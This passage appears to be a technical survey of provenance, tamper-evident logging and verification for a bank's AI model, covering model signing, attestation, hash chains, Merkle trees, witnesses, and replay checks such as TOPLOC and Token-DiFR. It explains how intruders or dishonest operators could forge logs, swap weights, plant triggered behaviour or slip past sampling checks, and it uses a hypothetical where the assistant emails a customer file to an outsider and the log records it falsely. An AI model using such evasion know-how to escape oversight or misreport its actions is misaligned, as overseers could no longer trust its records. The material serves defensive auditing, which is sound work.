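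If version 4 harms a customer, a valid signature is good evidence that the bank is responsible for the model, rather than somebody who tampered with the file later. This makes it hard to accept the Coalition for Secure AI's claim that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". The Coalition itself acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

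A signature on the model also doesn't cover anything the operator adds at deployment. The bank could cover these additions by signing one list for each release, with the hashes of the weights, system prompt, tool list, filter settings and routing rules. If anybody then changed the prompt without a new signed release, the next check would fail. The signed list would not help against a hostile document, which arrives during the conversation. If an intruder used an engineer's stolen account to approve a release, the list would carry a valid signature in the engineer's name.

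### Atlas: linking each operation to its inputs

A model signature covers the finished files but doesn't by itself establish which operation produced them, and an engineer could sign a false account of the training. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system from Intel Labs in which the computer that carries out an operation also attests to it. If the bank used Atlas to make version 4, the process would run as follows.

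1. A program called the attestation client hashes each input, here version 3 and the new dataset, and asks a verification service to check them before training starts.
2. The training code runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor. The hardware isolates the program's memory and can attest which software it has loaded.
3. The client monitors the run and records settings and changes to the weights.
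4. At the end, the client hashes the new weight file. It combines all these details in one record and signs it with a key generated inside the protected area. This is the attestation for the operation.
5. The client sends the attestation to a tamper-evident log that verifiers can read.

The links between operations come from the fourth step, because each new attestation also contains the hashes of its inputs' attestations. In simplified form, the attestation for version 4 is:

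A₄ = Sign( H(W₄), H(W₃), H(D), code and settings, H(A₃), H(A_D) )

H is the hash function, W₄ and W₃ are the two weight files, and D is the dataset. A₃ and A_D are the attestations that came with version 3 and the dataset. If somebody edits A₃, for example to remove a dataset from the history of version 3, its hash no longer matches the one inside A₄. To hide the edit, they would have to replace A₄ and the attestation for every later version, and change the log.

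The verifier first checks that the expected parties signed the records and that each artifact matches its known-good hash. It then checks the hardware-backed evidence that the right software ran. Finally, it follows the chain of attestations back as far as its policy requires. This lets it detect a missing step, steps in the wrong order, or an unauthorized operator.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested a prototype by fine-tuning a model that ranks search results and BERT, a small language model from 2018. Training took less than 8% longer in every test, mostly because of the time needed to generate the records. Verification time grew in proportion to the size of the model, and caching and parallel checks cut it by up to half. They call these tests preliminary and plan fuller ones. They analysed security by reasoning from the design and did not attack the running system. They also report difficulties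 with graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training large models and have had limited support for attestation. The 8% may therefore be a poor guide to how much longer the bank's training would take.

Atlas assumes that the hardware works correctly and that the verifiers and the log's operator are honest. If so, it would expose swapped weights or an example added to the dataset after the dataset's owner had recorded the hash, but not an example that was already there. The paper's list of artifacts includes training settings and licences but not system prompts, so the bank would have to add those itself.

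### FG-Trac: a record for each training example

From an Atlas record, the bank would learn which dataset it used to train version 3, but not what the training software did with any particular conversation in it. Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, built a system called FG-Trac to record this. It keeps five logs:

- The user log replaces each person's identifier with a hash of it.
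- The role log shows whether an example served for training, validation or testing.
- The attention log applies to models that combine several types of data, such as brain scans and patient details, and shows how much weight each type received.
- The contribution log contains scores for how strongly one example affected the model's handling of another.
- The action log contains times, model versions and computing costs.

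FG-Trac calculates the contribution scores at selected checkpoints. For a training example sⱼ and a target example sᵢ, the score is:

I(sⱼ → sᵢ) = Σ_c ∇ℓ(θ_c, sᵢ) · ∇ℓ(θ_c, sⱼ)

The loss ℓ measures the model's error on an example, and θ_c is the model's weights at checkpoint c. Each gradient ∇ℓ describes how the error would change if the weights moved slightly. When the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, and training on sⱼ tends to improve the model's answer for sᵢ. A negative score means that training on one example tends to worsen the model's answer for the other.

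Chen and colleagues compared models trained with and without FG-Trac on a standard set of small photographs and two sets of brain scans:

| Dataset | Examples | Accuracy without and with FG-Trac | Seconds per pass through the data, without and with | Size of the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 60,000 | 76.4%, 76.2% | 9.31, 9.47 | 1,199 MB |
| ABIDE (autism) | 871 | 82.0%, 82.0% | 0.53, 1.31 | 1,072 MB |
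| ADHD-200 | 582 | 82.4%, 82.7% | 0.28, 0.83 | 479 MB |

Accuracy and prediction time barely changed. Training took under 2% longer on the photographs, but about two and a half to three times as long on the brain scans.

Chen and colleagues write that sensitivity (the share of patients correctly identified) and specificity (the share of healthy people correctly identified) stayed within one standard deviation. But on ADHD-200, sensitivity rose from 89.6% to 91.8%, which is more than either standard deviation (1.0 and 0.7). This may be ordinary variation between training runs, but it weakens the claim that logging leaves the model unaffected.

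Using only the logs, the researchers could retrieve the history of every example, from its arrival to the predictions. The logs also matched the hashes that FG-Trac had stored on a blockchain. To check the scores, they looked at one photograph of a deer. It had strongly positive scores for other deer (about 9 to 12) and slightly negative ones for frogs, cats and horses (about −1.6). That is what one would hope for, but it's a single example and nobody had poisoned the data, so it doesn't show that the scores would pick out a malicious example.

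For the bank, the simpler logs are probably more useful than the contribution scores. If the bank suspected one training conversation, the logs would show when the training software used it and for which model versions. The contribution scores take much more computation, which grows with the number of weights multiplied by the number of training examples, checkpoints and targets. The tested models were tiny compared with a language model with billions of weights. FG-Trac also depends on the logging running as designed. Chen and colleagues say it doesn't deal with an operator who bypasses or suppresses the logs before their hashes reach the blockchain.

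### Which standards cover what, and who uses them

Atlas and FG-Trac are research prototypes. A bank that wanted to buy tools would instead look for ones that support at least one of the following standards, most of which began outside AI.

| Standard | What it covers | Main gap for a model's history |
|---|---|---|
| SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) | How a build process produced an artifact, with graded requirements for protecting that process | Written for software builds; long, costly training runs are harder to fit in |
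| in-toto | Signed claims across a chain of steps, and whether the expected party did each step in the expected order | The facts in each claim have to come from other tools |
| OpenSSF Model Signing | Origin and integrity of all the files in a model | No standard fields yet for training data or hardware in the June 2025 version |
| C2PA's guidance | Datasets, base models, fine-tuning, adapters, checkpoints and outputs | Merged models and combinations of models |
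| AI bill of materials | A list of the model's software dependencies and other components, with descriptive metadata | A list of parts doesn't show what happened during training |

These standards can be combined. The OpenSSF software writes its list of files as an in-toto statement, and Atlas stores its attestations in C2PA's format. A bill of materials may need to be signed by other means, because files in SPDX 2.3, a common format for bills of materials, are unsigned, according to C2PA.

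Model signing has the clearest adoption. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the software's first full release in April 2025. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that Google's model hub, Kaggle, has also integrated the format. There seems to be no public count of how many models carried a signature in 2026, or of how many users check one. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's deployment software compares checksums automatically but leaves customers to check the signature separately.

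Evidence for the other standards is thinner. In 2025, Spoczynski and colleagues found SLSA "beginning to see some use" for fine-tuning, and knew of no framework besides their own that used a bill-of-materials format to track a model's components. The Coalition for Secure AI describes three levels of maturity: signed files, signatures chained from one model to the next, and detailed attestations that software checks against a policy. NVIDIA's published signatures fit the first level. The bank can work at the third level for its own fine-tuning, but its model's lineage will probably begin with a downloaded model for which the bank has no training record and at most a signature.

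## Making records hard to alter unnoticed

A record of day 40 is useful only if nobody has changed it since. Suppose the bank keeps its traces in a log on the assistant's server, and somebody with full access to that server wants to hide the email. They have five options:

- Edit the entry, for example by replacing the outsider's address with the customer's own.
- Delete the entry.
- Cut off the end of the log, so that it seems to stop before 14:02:39.
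- Keep two versions of the log and show a different one to each reader.
- Write a false entry in the first place.

The mechanisms in this section can make the first four noticeable, but they do nothing about the fifth. They also can't stop an intruder from wiping the disk, so the bank needs a copy on another machine.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, the hash stored with each entry also covers the hash before it:

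h_i = H(h_{i−1} || entry_i)

The sign || means "followed by", and h₀ is a fixed starting value. The example below has three entries from day 40, with fictional hashes. The intruder changes "an outside address" in entry 2 to "the customer".

| Entry | Original hash | Hash recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the loan file | h₁ = 5c20… | 5c20… |
| 2. Emailed the file to an outside address | h₂ = a91e… | 37d4… |
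| 3. Told the customer it was done | h₃ = 0fb6… | e802… |

The stored h₂ no longer matches entry 2. If the intruder also replaces h₂, the stored h₃ no longer matches, because it was calculated from the old h₂. Deleting entry 2 breaks the chain at the same place.

But the hash function is public, so the intruder can recalculate both hashes and produce a valid chain. They can also delete entries 2 and 3, leaving a shorter chain that is still valid. The bank will detect either change only if someone out of the intruder's reach already holds 0fb6…. That hash protects the entries up to entry 3, but the record of anything the assistant does afterwards is unprotected until the next hash is sent off the server.

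*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested a hash chain on a log of 10,000 simulated agent actions by tampering with it at ten positions. The chain alone detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only those to the last entry, which has no entry after it. These figures evidently assume an attacker who does not change the later hashes. An attacker who recalculated them would have gone undetected at every position.

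The bank can maintain a chain without keeping every entry's contents forever. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that can later clear an entry's encrypted contents while leaving the entry's place in the chain intact.

### Keys that the logger overwrites

Secret keys offer some protection even before a hash has left the server. A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag calculated from an entry and a secret key, and nobody without the key can produce the right tag. An ordinary MAC is little use here, because an intruder who takes over the server also gets the key. In 1999 Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a way around this, now called forward-secure logging. After each entry, the logger calculates a new key from the old one and overwrites the old one. In simplified form:

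K_{i+1} = H(K_i)

An intruder who breaks in at 15:00 finds the key for 15:00, but can't recover the key that protected the email at 14:02:39, because nobody can run a hash function backwards. An auditor who kept a copy of the first key can calculate all the others and check every tag.

This exposes edits to entries from before the break-in. Cutting off the end needs more care, and one earlier system got it wrong. KennyLoggings stored old tags in readable form next to the log, as Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, point out. An intruder could delete the most recent entries and put back the tag that had been valid before them. Their own system, Nitro, keeps one running tag that combines the tags of all entries so far:

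T_i = T_{i−1} ⊕ MAC(K_i, entry_i)

The symbol ⊕ means exclusive or, which combines two values bit by bit. To shorten the log by 100 entries, the intruder would need the running tag from 100 entries ago, and the keys needed to work back to it are gone. Nitro saves some old tags so that an auditor can tell how much of a damaged log is still genuine, but it encrypts them first.

Many loggers queue events and process them a moment later, so a fast attacker can change the queue in between. Nitro instead calculates the tag in the operating system's kernel as the event happens.

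After the break-in, the intruder holds the current key and can add any entry, with a valid tag. Forward-secure keys also work only if whoever kept the log was honest until the break-in. If the bank's own engineers held the first key, they could rewrite the whole log, so in Nitro the auditor generates that key.

### Merkle trees

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) starts from the harsher assumption that nobody can ever trust the logger. The logger then has to prove to outsiders that it is working correctly, and a hash chain makes such proofs very long. Proving that one event belongs to a log of 80 million might take 800 MB with a hash chain, compared with 3 KB in the paper's prototype.

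The saving comes from arranging the hashes in a Merkle tree. With four entries:

L₁ = H(entry 1), L₂ = H(entry 2), L₃ = H(entry 3), L₄ = H(entry 4)

N₁₂ = H(L₁ || L₂), N₃₄ = H(L₃ || L₄)

R₄ = H(N₁₂ || N₃₄)

R₄ is the root. Changing any record changes its hash and every hash above it, including the root, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* shows with a similar four-record tree. The logger signs the root and gives it to outsiders, who can then ask for two kinds of proof.

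An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For entry 2, the bank supplies the entry together with L₁ and N₃₄. The reader hashes the entry to get L₂, combines it with L₁ to get N₁₂, combines that with N₃₄, and checks that the result is R₄. The reader sees only hashes of the other entries, so the bank could prove to one customer what it logged about them without showing anybody else's data. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. For a log of a billion entries, the proof needs about 30 hashes, or about 960 bytes at 32 bytes each.

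A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains the older one unchanged. Suppose the log had four entries at noon and has six an hour later. The new root is:

R₆ = H(R₄ || N₅₆)

An auditor who saved R₄ at noon asks for N₅₆, combines it with R₄, and compares the result with the new signed root. If the bank had altered any of the first four entries since noon, it could not find a value for N₅₆ that made the two match. When the old log ends partway through a branch, the proof needs a few more hashes but stays short. Crosby and Wallach call their version a history tree because the logger can recalculate any earlier root from it by treating the later entries as empty.

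Proofs only help if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach argue that if whoever controls the logger knows that nobody will check a new event, they can tamper with it safely, so the log isn't really tamper-evident.

### Witnesses and public logs

None of the methods described so far can detect the fourth option, showing different logs to different readers. The bank could show its auditor a log with the email in it and its regulator a log without it. Both logs would have valid hashes and signatures. In the Flight Recorder tests, neither the chain nor the Merkle tree detected any of the ten forked logs.

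Readers can detect this by comparing roots. If the auditor and the regulator hold different roots for the same moment, the bank's signatures on them prove that it kept two logs. An outside party called a witness can do the comparing. It saves each root and accepts a new one only with a proof that the new log extends the old one. In Crosby and Wallach's scheme, whoever submits an event immediately passes the root they receive to the auditors, so that they can't later help the logger roll the event back. The auditors also exchange roots with each other. Each root needs to be checked by only one auditor, and at least one auditor must be honest.

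The best-known working example is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates with which websites prove their identity. *Right to History* (2026) reports that it now covers billions of certificates, and proposes the same kind of log for the actions of AI agents. According to Google's description of such logs, each user can easily make some checks, such as whether an entry is included. Other checks require downloading the whole log, and Google expects a few dedicated auditors to do those. The bank can't publish its customers' conversations, but it can publish the roots, since these reveal nothing about the entries.

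*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that if the operator's own organisation runs an append-only log, readers still have to trust the operator. In *Accountability of Things*, Koisser and Sadeghi (2023) instead assign this role to an outside "log notary", which could be the device's manufacturer or a regulator. Each device sends the notary a hash and a time for every log entry and keeps the entry itself. The notary builds one tree an hour and publishes its root. Anyone who interacted with the device can get a receipt, which is an inclusion proof for the entry recording that interaction. If the bank's mail supplier held a receipt for the email of day 40, it could prove that the bank had logged the email, even if the bank later destroyed the log.

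An outside party can also certify when a record existed. *NovaFabric* (2026) seals the record of a whole agent session and adds a trusted timestamp, a signed statement from a separate authority that a given hash existed at a given moment. An engineer who falsified the record on day 45 could not get a timestamp for day 40.

### A public blockchain or a witnessed log

A public blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers maintain together, so no single party can rewrite it. Operators can use one instead of a witness. The Flight Recorder groups events into batches and posts one 32-byte root for each. FG-Trac, the system for tracking training examples, also posts only roots, and in both systems the entries stay with the operator. With the roots posted, the Flight Recorder's verifier detected all ten forks.

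The price depends on how often the operator posts. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing charge for 100 posts on a test network and converted it to dollars at assumed fees. Each post cost about $6.89 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and about a quarter of a cent on a "layer 2", a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum. If the bank posted a root every minute, it would pay roughly $9,900 a day on Ethereum or $3.30 on the layer 2. If the assumed fees are about right, expense is no longer much of an objection to public blockchains, at least for an operator willing to use a layer 2. Koisser and Sadeghi had dismissed public blockchains in 2023 as slow and expensive.

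A witnessed log has no fee per root, but someone has to run a server and find a witness. Bindschaedler and colleagues rate the log's cost per event as low and the blockchain's as medium, but they did not test the two side by side.

With a blockchain, two organisations in a dispute need not have agreed on a witness beforehand, and the root survives if the operator goes out of business. Some prior arrangement is still needed, because a reader has to know which account on the ledger belongs to the bank, and the bank has to publish that somewhere else. The bank must also supply the entries and the proofs. If it has lost them, the root shows only that a log once existed. An operator can also post the root late to gain time to alter entries, so somebody has to watch for delays, which is a large part of a witness's job.

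For the bank, a witnessed log is probably the better choice because it already has an auditor and a regulator. Bindschaedler and colleagues similarly conclude that a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain where the parties have agreed on an auditor. A blockchain makes more sense if the bank's assistant takes on tasks from the agents of foreign companies that share no auditor with the bank.

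### Write-once storage and protected hardware

Write-once storage accepts new data but doesn't allow stored data to be changed or erased. This blocks the first three options for every entry that reaches it. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider write-once storage combined with a hash chain sufficient for an organisation's internal audits. However, Crosby and Wallach note in their slides that its security depends on the device operating correctly, whereas readers can check a cryptographic proof themselves. Write-once storage also doesn't stop the bank from giving a doctored copy to a reader who never sees the device.

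Some loggers use special hardware to close the gap between an event and its record. HardLog and OmniLog send each entry to an external device before the computer continues, and NoDrop keeps the log in a region of memory that an Intel processor isolates. Zhao and colleagues object that the waiting slows busy machines considerably and that many cloud servers lack the hardware. The delay need not always be large, though, as *Right to History* cites an earlier design for append-only memory in trusted hardware with an overhead of about 4%.

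Hardware could also help with missing log entries. If the program that passes on the assistant's tool calls ran in a protected environment, it could attest to its own code, and a reader of the log could check that nobody had replaced it with a version that leaves some calls out. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose this for the Flight Recorder but haven't built it.

### How fast these systems run

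The published measurements cover quite different jobs, so the rows below are not a ranking.

| System | Job | Result |
|---|---|---|
| History tree (Crosby and Wallach) | Adding and signing events on one processor core in 2009 | 1,750 events a second, or 10,500 with the signing done elsewhere |
| Log notary (Koisser and Sadeghi) | Processing log entries from many devices on one server | About 700,000 entries a second |
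| Nitro (Zhao and colleagues) | Tagging operating-system events under extreme load | Up to 2.2% of log data lost, against 31 to 98% for QuickLog2, an earlier secure logger |
| Agent Flight Recorder (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | Recording an agent's tool calls | Median of 47.6 microseconds per event, against 20.3 for plain logging |

The full system in the Flight Recorder paper takes about 27 microseconds longer per event than plain logging. The paper says it "adds" about 48 microseconds, but that figure is the total. Roughly one event in 100 takes about 30 milliseconds because the recorder then has to sign a root, which a real deployment could do in the background. Most of the events were simulated. On 38 events from a real coding agent, the system added about 14 microseconds. That is negligible beside the model's own response time, so speed is no reason for the bank to leave its agent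 log unprotected.

Operating-system logs are harder to protect because a busy server produces a huge number of events. The losses in the table came from overload, with no attacker present, but an investigator is missing those entries just as if an intruder had deleted them. Even eAudit, a fast logger that uses no cryptography, lost up to 4.9% of entries in the same tests.

### An unaltered record can be false

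All these mechanisms preserve a record as it was written, even if it is false. If the assistant's software logs "emailed the file to the customer" when it emailed an outsider, the chain, the tree and the witnesses will protect the false entry. Investigators in 2026 had to work with agent transcripts that were partly false.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains why omissions from a log are hard to detect. Suppose the bank claims that a person approved every email the assistant sent outside the bank in March. In one possible history, the assistant sent three emails, all approved. In another, it also sent a fourth without approval, and its software left that email out of the log. Both histories produce the same log, including the signatures. No check of the log alone can distinguish them, so an honest auditor has to answer "undecidable".

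An outside record can reveal that a log is missing an entry. In the paper's constructed example, a signed and chained log lists three emails with attachments and passes verification, but the mail gateway, which another team runs, has delivered four. The gateway's record shows that a fourth email exists, but not who sent it, because a person may have used the same account.

Such a claim is much easier to disprove than to support. One outside email that the assistant certainly sent is enough to disprove it, if a complete list of approvals doesn't include that email. Supporting the claim takes independent records that cover the whole month and would have revealed any unapproved email. The argument assumes that the gateway is accurate and outside the audited team's control, which the bank would have to establish separately.

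*Hearsay*, a 2026 preprint cited by Zhao, describes an experiment that planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. The log's own hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The number of cases is small, but one would expect the hash chain to miss them because it cannot check the log against what really happened.

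The recorder must therefore be outside the control of anyone or anything it records. At the bank, the mail gateway, the login system and the model server should each write their own log, under accounts that neither the assistant nor its engineers can use, and send the log's root to a witness.

An intruder who altered the system prompt for an hour could not later remove the edit from a protected log without being noticed, provided the edit had reached the log. Swapping the weights would leave a hash that nobody could alter later. The log would also preserve the text of any document the assistant read. It would help less with a poisoned training example or a stolen account, because the record would already be misleading when the software wrote it.

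## Checking that the running model is the one on record

The bank's entry for day 40 gives the hash of version 4, and a protected log can show that nobody has changed the entry since. But an intruder could have put a different weight file on server 3 that morning and restored version 4 in the evening. How well the bank can test for this depends on what it can examine. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) groups investigations by what the investigator has: the weights and training records, only the logs of the deployed system, or only its inputs and outputs, which support the least confident conclusions. The bank has all of these for its own model, but a company that rents a model may have only the inputs and outputs.

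### Hashing the weights that the server loaded

Hashing the file on disk on day 45 can't show which model ran on day 40, so the bank relies on the hash that the model server recorded. Rehashing many gigabytes for every message would be slow, so the system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at start-up and reuses the result for every later answer. If server 3 works this way, an intruder who swaps the file on disk doesn't affect the running model or its recorded hash until the next restart. After that, every trace contains a different hash.

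The old hash would stay in place if an intruder altered the weights in memory after start-up, or replaced the server program with a copy that writes 7be1… no matter what it loads.

The bank may also lack a good reference hash. Developers usually sign full-precision weights, while many users run a quantised file that a third party made from them. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories for one popular file format on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. None recorded the full build environment, such as the compiler and its rounding settings, so an outsider couldn't repeat the quantisation from the records and be sure of getting the same file, bit for bit.

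In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight files on ordinary x86 processors after supplying two undisclosed settings. Accepting a near match instead of an exact one would be risky, because in their tests tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as rounding, and the statistical check missed a targeted edit. If the bank serves a 4-bit copy of version 4, it should record the compiler settings and repeat the quantisation once while it still has the same machines.

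### Remote attestation

Remote attestation deals with the replaced server program. It lets an auditor on another machine check which software a server started with:

1. The auditor sends a random number, so that the server can't reuse an old reply.
2. Protected hardware in the server, which hashed the software at launch, signs that hash together with the random number.
3. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software.

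A server with a graphics processor (GPU) needs two such statements. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which an Intel processor signs a statement about the software and the NVIDIA GPU supplies its own report. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted session only after both pass.

The launch hash covers the server program, but the weights are a separate file that the program loads. In the *Attestable Audit* (2026) design, the program therefore hashes the weights and adds the result to the signed evidence. The auditor can trust the weight hash because they have already checked the code that computed it.

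*Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) points out that attestation certifies the installed software but does not guarantee what the device computes afterwards. An extension called proof of execution adds a signed statement that a given function ran on a given input and produced a given output. The *Trusted Model Environment* system produces such a statement for a language model, linking the answer to the weights, inputs and system prompt. If the bank had one for 14:02 on day 40, it could almost rule out swapped weights.

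The hardware also has to be secure. Spoczynski and colleagues say Atlas doesn't protect against physical attacks or attacks that infer secrets from signals such as timing. An attestation, like a signature, can't reveal a backdoor in the approved weights.

A company that rents a model may get only the provider's signature on each answer. *AEX* (2026), which proposes such signatures, lists what they do not prove, including the exact weights, the hardware and the absence of hidden prompts.

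### Re-running part of the training

With training records, a verifier can check whether the recorded training really produces the weights. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The trainer stores checkpoints at regular intervals, the data used between them, and the training settings. The verifier picks some intervals, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, trains again on the recorded data, and compares the result with the next stored checkpoint:

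‖W′ − W‖ ≤ ε

W′ is the verifier's result, W is the stored checkpoint, and ε is a tolerance for rounding differences. Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a training history for a stolen model would take at least as much work as training it honestly.

Other researchers soon found forgeries that took less computation. In 2022 Zhang, Liu and colleagues adjusted data points until a training step on them appeared to lead to whatever checkpoint the forger wanted. Fang and colleagues then showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023) that forgeries could take even less computation and work across more settings of the verifier. They concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version of proof-of-learning without a better theory of how neural networks train.

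Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud responded with proof-of-training-data in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The trainer must commit to the random seed in advance, which leaves less freedom to choose starting weights or a data order that suits a forgery. Models also briefly overfit to the data they have just seen, so a genuine checkpoint should do unusually well on the latest examples, and the verifier can test this without retraining. These checks caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time. They make cheating harder but don't guarantee that it takes any minimum amount of work.

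If the bank had hired a contractor to train version 4, it could use such a proof to check that the file came from the agreed dataset. As with Atlas, this check would miss a poisoned example already in that dataset. If the contractor had secretly added 50 examples, re-running the training interval that used them might expose them, unless they changed the weights by less than the tolerance. Fine-tuning is short enough that the bank could re-run all of it.

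### Why a replay rarely matches exactly

The bank can also replay the day 40 conversation on a trusted copy of version 4. Investigators also use replay to look for causes, but here the bank only needs to show which model answered. Even with the same context and seed, the replay often produces different text.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions matters:

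(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. The number of other customers writing at the same moment can therefore alter the last digits of the assistant's calculations. This usually makes no difference to the output, but when two words are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different outputs, although the model always picked its top-rated word.

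One solution is software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), LMSYS measured an average slowdown of about 34% and expected better code to reduce it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has since claimed minimal overhead for its own version.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, takes a different approach and leaves the software alone. He found that a verifier can reproduce every bit if the operator records five things:

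- the GPU model
- the exact weights, as quantised
- how the operator splits the model across GPUs
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at each step

All of these stay the same for weeks except the batch size, which is one whole number per step. In Cankaya's tests, the number of requests affected the result, but the wording of other customers' requests never did. He also wrote a program that reproduces a small model's calculations exactly on ordinary processors, so the verifier doesn't need the same GPU. The exception was some software for quantised models, in which GPU cores add their results in whatever order they finish. The bank would have to check that its 4-bit copy doesn't run on such software.

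### Replay with a tolerance

If the operator didn't record the batch size, the verifier has to allow for differences in rounding. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares numbers inside the model instead of words. At every 32nd token, the server takes the several thousand numbers output by the model's last layer and keeps the 128 largest, since rounding affects these least, packed into 258 bytes. Later, a verifier feeds the whole conversation, including the answer, through a trusted copy of the model and compares the numbers. This takes a single pass, which is much faster than generating the answer again token by token.

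A computer stores each number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. TOPLOC rejects an answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits differ too much on average. Unaltered runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents across different GPUs and software, while runs with an altered system prompt had at least 67, even when the alteration was a short instruction to praise tacos.

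TOPLOC made no errors in these tests. But Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds from the error statistics of their own experiments, so it could do worse on new data. They also expect slight fine-tuning and small prompt edits to be significantly harder to detect, and a careful intruder would probably choose one of those.

Karvonen and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which is that matching numbers show that the trusted model can process the text, but not that it wrote it. A dishonest operator could write an answer by hand, run the trusted model over it, and pass the check.

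Their own method, Token-DiFR, uses the random seed to prevent this. Many servers choose each token by computing a score for every candidate and taking the highest:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's rating of token i, T is the temperature, and gᵢ is a random number calculated from the seed. A verifier who knows the seed can compute the same scores on a trusted copy. If the verifier's winner is a and the log contains b, the gap is:

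δ = z_a − z_b

In honest runs, over 98% of logged tokens match the trusted copy's top-scoring token, so their gap is zero. Suppose the trusted copy scores "adviser" 12.10 and "advisor" 12.08, and the log has "advisor". The gap of 0.02 looks like rounding, whereas a gap of 6 would suggest a different model or different settings. To set the tolerance, the verifier runs the approved model on trusted machines and measures the gaps. It then flags an operator whose average gap over many tokens exceeds that tolerance.

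The table gives detection as AUC, measured at false-alarm rates of about 1%. AUC is a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Activation-DiFR is a variant that stores a compressed summary of the model's internal numbers.

| Method | Extra load on the server | Detection | Weak points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | 8 bytes and 0.26 ms per token | No errors in its developers' tests | Slight fine-tuning, small prompt edits, text the model didn't write |
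| Token-DiFR | None, if the seed is known | 4-bit copy: AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens | The smallest changes, when the verifier allows for several kinds of GPU |
| Activation-DiFR | Often under 1 byte per token, up to 30 in the hardest case | 4-bit copy: AUC above 0.999 with 2 tokens | Text the model didn't write |

Subtler changes take more text to detect. When the server compressed only the model's working memory of the conversation, Token-DiFR typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one of the three models tested, Token-DiFR's standard score could not reliably distinguish a sampling temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on mixed GPUs.

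A mathematical proof of the whole calculation would make replay unnecessary. But Ong and colleagues estimate that one proof system would need about 23 days to generate the proof for a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights.

### How many outputs to check

Replaying every output would be expensive, so a verifier checks a random sample. Let f be the share of outputs that an altered model produced, d the chance that a check catches one of them, and n the number of checks. The chance of catching at least one is:

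1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ

With f = 1% and d = 1, 300 checks give about 95%. If d is only 0.5, the same 300 checks give 78%.

The value of d depends heavily on how the model was altered. In a test on a small model, *FlashProve-Next* (2026) reports a detection value of 1.0 for one type of check when the cheat substituted another model, but 0.033 when the cheat stored the same weights in a simulated 8-bit format. If d were 0.033 and f were still 1%, the verifier would need about 9,100 checks for a 95% chance of detection.

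Cankaya applies the same formula with d = 1. He calculates that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who misreports 0.1% of outputs, and that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors could run the checks regardless of the operator's traffic. But his 3,200 outputs come from 50 batches of 64. If an operator altered whole batches, the checks would be equivalent to something closer to 50 independent ones, and the chance of exposure would fall to about 5%.

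A swap that lasted one day in a 90-day log would affect about 1% of the bank's outputs if traffic was even. The bank could find it with about 300 checks spread over the whole log, or with a few from server 3 on the right day. This works if the intruder's model answers everyone differently from how version 4 would. If it behaves like version 4 except when a particular phrase appears, d is close to zero for ordinary conversations, and even thousands of checks may miss the swap.

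### Testing a model through queries alone

A customer who uses a model through an API (an interface to the provider's servers) may not know the seed or the batch size. For an open-weight model, the customer can at least run a trusted copy and statistically compare its answers with those from the API.

*Model Equality Testing* (2025), by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, does this with text alone. It measures how similar the API's answers are to the trusted copy's, and how similar the answers within each set are to one another. If the two sets differ by more than chance would explain, the API is running a different model or different settings. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers distributed differently from those of Meta's published weights. Undeclared quantisation or a software fault can cause such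 a difference, as can a different model.

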